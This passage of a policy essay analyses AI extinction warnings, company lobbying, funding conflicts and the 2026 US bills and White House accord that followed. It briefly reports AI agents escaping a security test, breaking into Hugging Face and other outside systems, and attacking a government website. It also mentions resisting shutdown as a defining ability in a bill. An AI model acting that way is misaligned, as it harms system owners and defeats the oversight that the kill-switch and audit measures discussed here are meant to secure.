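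OpenAI also sought lighter duties in Europe. Documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* show that the company met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. In it, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that the company "got what they asked for", though the documents can't show whether Parliament would have dropped the amendment anyway. OpenAI replied that officials had requested the paper and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for a lighter burden.

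While touring capitals and calling for global regulation in the spring of 2023, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark. A critic can reconcile the two positions by arguing that the company welcomed rules for powerful models it had yet to build and resisted rules for the products it was selling. This is the most plausible form of the charge, because it combines the arguments about distraction and incumbency and explains both the Senate testimony and the Brussels paper. It doesn't explain why OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a bill about models nobody had yet built.

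In September 2026 OpenAI changed its position again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's policy chief, asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to cover only a "handful" of laboratories, without restricting open models or entrenching incumbents. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing two of them, because Governor Newsom signed those bills the same day, as The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reported.

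This position fits the incumbency claim better than OpenAI's earlier ones did. Like Amodei in his essay, Lehane calls for audits in his statement and doesn't mention liability. Still, a threshold that exempts start-ups protects them until they approach the frontier, and in Erickson's account the company nearest the frontier is Meta. By Erickson's figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit in a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI had never made an annual profit, so an audit fee wouldn't trouble Meta. A ban on releasing open models would affect it more, but OpenAI says it doesn't want such a ban.

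Sacks's dare is also a poor test of sincerity. Two leaders who both want to slow down may each keep going for fear that the other won't, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down together. Sacks is right, however, that such an agreement would reduce competition whatever its motive.

### Paying for the people who warn

The warning also comes from people with little to sell. Alexander (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety closely, lists some of them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at leading AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but that can't explain why Yoshua Bengio turned to activism without working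 for a frontier company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. The researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the alarm of September 2026 probably gave up shares as well. LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who now runs an AI company, is also the only one who isn't worried.

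Critics answer that independence depends on who funds the work. Müller and Spielkamp say that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has put $336 million into AI safety research. In 2022 its technology fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who ran the Senate's closed forums on AI in 2023. Politico reported in December 2023 that the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

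Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. The Daily Wire cites a researcher's tally of grants that a fund made on Tallinn's behalf, including $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of superintelligence, and $516,000 to Encode, which campaigns for AI laws.

These are real conflicts of interest, and a senator's staff should know about them, but they are clearer evidence of access than of influence. In May 2024 Heinrich's group published a plan that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and proposed no licences. Encode sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was trying to soften it, so Encode wasn't following the company's position. Other donors have no such stake. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*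 (2026) cites as one sign of concern about existential risk, and its main donor, Vitalik Buterin, made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

### Danger as advertisement

The claim that the warning promotes AI companies rests on the idea that a machine clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do commercial work such as accounting. A prospective investor or a young engineer might hear the warning that way. In 2019, OpenAI got a great deal of publicity by withholding the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was too easy to misuse. It released the full model that November.

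The claim that warnings serve the companies that repeat them is clearer for capabilities they already sell than for extinction, because nobody can buy a superintelligence that escapes its maker. For example, OpenAI's rating of Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability is a warning to a government and also a selling point to a bank that wants to find security flaws in its own software.

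Companies should want more of the warnings if they are good advertising, but in April 2026, when industry leaders were facing personal attacks, Lehane asked them to tone down their rhetoric (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*). A month later he said that bad politics could crush the AI companies (Axios, 2026, *Reimagining government + business + AI*). Erickson, who argues for the incumbency claim, cites a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk when it sold shares to the public. The Daily Wire grants that telling television viewers your product may eliminate humanity looks like self-sabotage, but suggests that promotion and regulatory capture together explain it. No study has measured whether warnings of extinction win customers. Sales have grown quickly since 2023, but the models have also improved quickly, which could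 also explain the growth.

Alexander's most useful evidence is that Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of getting rival organisations to cooperate on safety. He can't have invented the worry to sell Claude. He could still find it useful now, and people who believed early that AI would be immensely powerful had more reason than most to start AI companies.

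### When a convenient warning may be true

A warning can be sincere, self-interested and correct at once. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It had reason to hope it would sell the substitutes. But the ozone layer was thinning regardless of DuPont's interests, and governments would have acted too late if they had waited for support from a manufacturer with nothing to gain.

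A legislator who learns that a company profits from its warning has learned little about the danger and should look for evidence from people without the same stake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the policy attention given to existential risk needs a correspondingly strong argument, and it challenges recent versions of the leading one, that advanced AI would tend to seek power. Whether AI would do so doesn't depend on the sincerity or financial interests of the people making the argument.

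Motive matters more when legislators choose the remedy. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how preachers and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the preachers on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans helped their trade. The bootleggers profited even though the preachers were sincere. In AI policy, companies' self-interest is best looked for in the details where their proposals differ from those of safety campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for liability as well as audits, and the companies' proposals of September 2026 left liability out. Other such details are whether a law restricts open models and who pays the auditors. Financial interest doesn't always predict someone's position. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, said in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI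 want could create an oligopoly, from which he would presumably profit.

The choice of evaluator raises the same problem. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks and access badges at the leading companies and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable one. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from its models. It agreed that the risk was low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A captive evaluator would be unlikely to write that. A government with its own testers would depend less on METR's independence. Britain has its own testers, but it still can't make a company hand over a model.

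## Why did the warnings of September 2026 bring a voluntary accord and not a law?

Congress passed no AI safety law that autumn because President Trump and the Republican leaders opposed new rules, few working days remained before the November elections, and the lawmakers who wanted a law disagreed about what to put in it. Instead, on 29 September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising among other things to let outsiders audit their safety controls. Meta's chief executive had drafted it, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

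Conditions had rarely been so favourable for the existential-threat frame. An AI agent had recently broken out of a test, the warning came from employees of the companies concerned, and the heads of several of those companies were asking for a slowdown.

### A demand prepared in advance

The 2023 extinction statement named a problem but proposed no remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, signed this one too, as did Steve Bannon. The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not.

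ControlAI took the same demand to legislators in Britain, Canada and the United States, usually in private briefings. One campaigner reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers, over 40 of whom now support the campaign publicly. These are the campaign's own counts, and public support isn't a vote for legislation. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill, but a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law unless the government makes time for it.

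Showing that the briefings mattered would require comparing the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed with similar ones it hadn't, to see who spoke up first in September. Without that comparison, the campaign's clearest achievement is having made "ban superintelligence" a familiar demand by the time people were looking for one.

### From the breach to the resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawmakers responded well before anyone resigned. Two days after the disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were soon due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate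 Intelligence Committee. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* described a routine safety story that had turned into a national-security one.

Even the proposal to ban superintelligence may have come before the resignation. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates it to 3 September, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did not formally unveil the bill until the 23rd. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered outside systems without permission.

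On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

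Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic, which made it hard to call his warning marketing. Hubinger still worked there, and many people saw his post as either a blunder or marketing, since the company was weeks from selling shares to the public.

Members of both parties took up the warning within three days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens who had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Moran was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

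The companies' leaders followed on 12 September, when Amodei said the industry must slow down and Altman agreed. Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

AI companies that agreed to slow down together faced a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A statute would have avoided much of this risk, because obeying the same law is not an agreement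 among competitors.

### What the bills would do

Most of the bills in Congress deal with the loss of human control over AI, but they differ on who would have the power to stop a model.

| Bill | What it would require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers of the largest commercial systems keep the ability to shut them down and report incidents within 15 days; the Department of Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
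| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits; the Commerce Department may suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk; states may not add certain duties | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A permanent ban; a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced, no vote |
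| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department tests advanced models, including for loss of control | Introduced, no vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Every advanced model on sale in the United States has a kill switch, which the company controls | One senator's objection blocked it on 16 September |

The Kill Switch Act only loosely fits the event that made it newsworthy, the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu and Moran had probably written most of the bill before they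 heard about the breach, since two days is little time to draft one.

The ban, by contrast, may reach too far. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to stop the system. Existing models have already done the first two. If a few of these abilities were enough to meet the definition, the government would have to decide whether companies already own systems that Sanders and Casar want to prohibit.

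Supporters of the FRONTIER Act disagreed about pre-emption. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which would limit later versions of California's SB 53. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Without pre-emption, the bill offers much less to the companies and Republicans who dislike state rules.

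### Three weeks in the Senate

Congress had little time to pass a law. When Coxon resigned, the House had about a week of work left before its six-week election recess. Senator Rick Scott listed the unfinished business, including a budget, and asked reporters whether they really thought Congress would get AI done. Kennedy himself said that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

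Kennedy therefore sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate if no member objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, Paul could contest the action without disputing the frame. He took little political risk, because few people will remember a senator who asked for more study.

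Warner failed in the same way. On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. A Republican then blocked Warner's own safety bill by objecting to it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, notes that the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. The Senate could still pass bills that nobody opposed, but the shortage of time left only a procedure in which a single objection could block a bill.

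President Trump backed the objectors. On 14 September he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Johnson's framing of AI as a race mattered more than most people's because the Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on. At the United Nations a week later, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

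Some Republicans disagreed with the president without wanting a law. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to codify some of them later. The accord took almost exactly this form.

### The accord and its author

Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four "layers" of control that the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of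 the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

No government body appoints the auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The accord says it may "make sense to codify" the steps in law one day. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, but Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight.

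The idea for the accord came from a company. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Speaker Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president in late September. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch on the 29th. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026) adds that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

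This was the third time in four months that the companies had a say in federal terms for their own oversight. An executive order of 2 June asked them to voluntarily show the government new models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed and edited a draft of the framework for carrying out the order, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites.

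Johnson had already said that the companies could police themselves, and Trump had already refused new rules, so Zuckerberg's authorship doesn't show that he changed the president's mind. Zuckerberg gave them a text that fitted both positions when doing nothing had become awkward. More than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. On this reading, the companies chose what went into the accord, but Trump's opposition had already ruled out a law.

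Safety advocates gained something from the accord, because it relies on outside evaluators. Administration officials had distrusted these evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want slower AI development, and David Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump signed the accord two weeks after the "hoax" post. But Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the accord adds little to their commitments. It contains no slowdown, though Amodei and Musk had both called for one that month. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

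The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. A company that misses a date will face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

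The accord's name is a small defeat for the campaigners, who had spent a year teaching legislators that superintelligence meant a particular and dangerous kind of system. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, saying that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The government's term now covers all AI, including spam filters, so a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban all AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump also used the term that day to describe a race with China, saying that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins".

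### Power bills, jobs or extinction?

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters in ten states sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned construction outright and others only advised officials, and trackers count them differently.

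The figures campaigners quote most come from an NBC exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor. News reports disagree about what the subject was. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as being about data centres, while other reports describe it as being about AI and data centres together. If it covered both, a voter who feared extinction and one who feared higher electricity bills would have given the same answer.

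In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked why, 28% cited environmental damage, 15% harm to their quality of life, and 10% higher utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind.

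That survey came before Coxon's post, so it can't show what the post changed. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, 11 points more than in August, but the exit poll covered voters rather than adults in general, and its question was different. Many of the local measures must also have been on their way to the ballot before September, because campaigners usually have to file them weeks or months ahead.

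Although Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, he told reporters that data centres stood for voters' anxiety about job losses and rising energy prices, rather than fears about AI safety. This agrees with the October poll by ABC News and its partners, in which about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. Neither worry decided the election alone. Voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were not the most important issue.

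The August researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This opposition may have won Democrats votes, or Democratic candidates may have persuaded people who already liked them to oppose data centres. The technology companies' political spending did not prevent any of this.

Complaints about power and water also changed what officials did, which the extinction warning had not. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. The group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on construction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance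 a bill that would have the federal energy regulator protect households from the costs of data centres. The bill would also change federal permit rules, so some senators may have supported it to speed up building. Still, no bill about losing control of AI had come near such a vote.

Moratoriums on data centres would slow AI a little if enough places adopted them, whatever the voters' motives. But developers may build in other states, and blocking a data centre gives a town no say over what models do.

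### What the new majority can and can't do

Several politicians who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe will have more power in January. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect for Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. They won in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, so their victories are weak evidence of what voters thought of those views.

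Democrats still need Republican votes to pass a law the president opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, also found no consensus among Democratic senators on which ideas could get into a final bill or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

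### The breach, the insider and the frame

By Keck and Sikkink's stages of influence, the warnings quickly succeeded at the first, setting the agenda, and partly succeeded at the next two, changing official language and procedures. Extinction had been a subject for specialists, and now members of Congress had to have a view on it. Trump went from "hoax" to "morally binding" but did not accept that the danger was existential. The procedural gains are the planned audits and a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members. Federal law has not changed. Nobody can yet judge the companies' conduct, because the first deadline has not passed.

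At least two of the five bills were probably in preparation before the breach. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, as Broadband Breakfast reports, and Lieu and Moran had little time to write theirs after the breach. The breach gave lawmakers a reason to press for a law. Sanders's office cited it to justify the ban, and ten House members of both parties cited agents escaping from controlled environments when they urged their leaders in September to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The accord's promise that models will not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways" describes what had just happened at Hugging Face, and none of its four layers mentions extinction or a loss of human control over the future.

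The breach alone did not bring the companies to the White House. In the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's post, members of Congress introduced bills and arranged meetings. The accord came three weeks after the post. Coxon and Hubinger had a credibility that outside campaigners lacked, and millions of people learned from them what researchers had been telling one another for years. But some kind of meeting might have happened anyway, because OpenAI's agents were also found to have attacked an Australian government website, the elections were approaching, and three company heads had called for a slowdown.

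Warnings of extinction from AI long predated September 2026. Hinton had put the risk at 10 to 20%, and Musk had put it as high as 20%. These warnings can't by themselves explain why Congress paid attention when it did. Combined with the breach, they could have mattered by leading people to see it as an early sign of extinction risk, when a hacked company would otherwise have been a matter for cybersecurity specialists.

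Lawmakers did not need to see AI as an existential threat to want a law. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* quotes Warner saying in an interview that "This talk about human extinction is over the top", yet he tried harder than most to pass a bill before the new Congress. He feared that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. Sanders calls AI "an existential threat to humanity" and so proposes to ban artificial superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a staff member at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass. Of the five bills, only the ban would make little sense to someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched.
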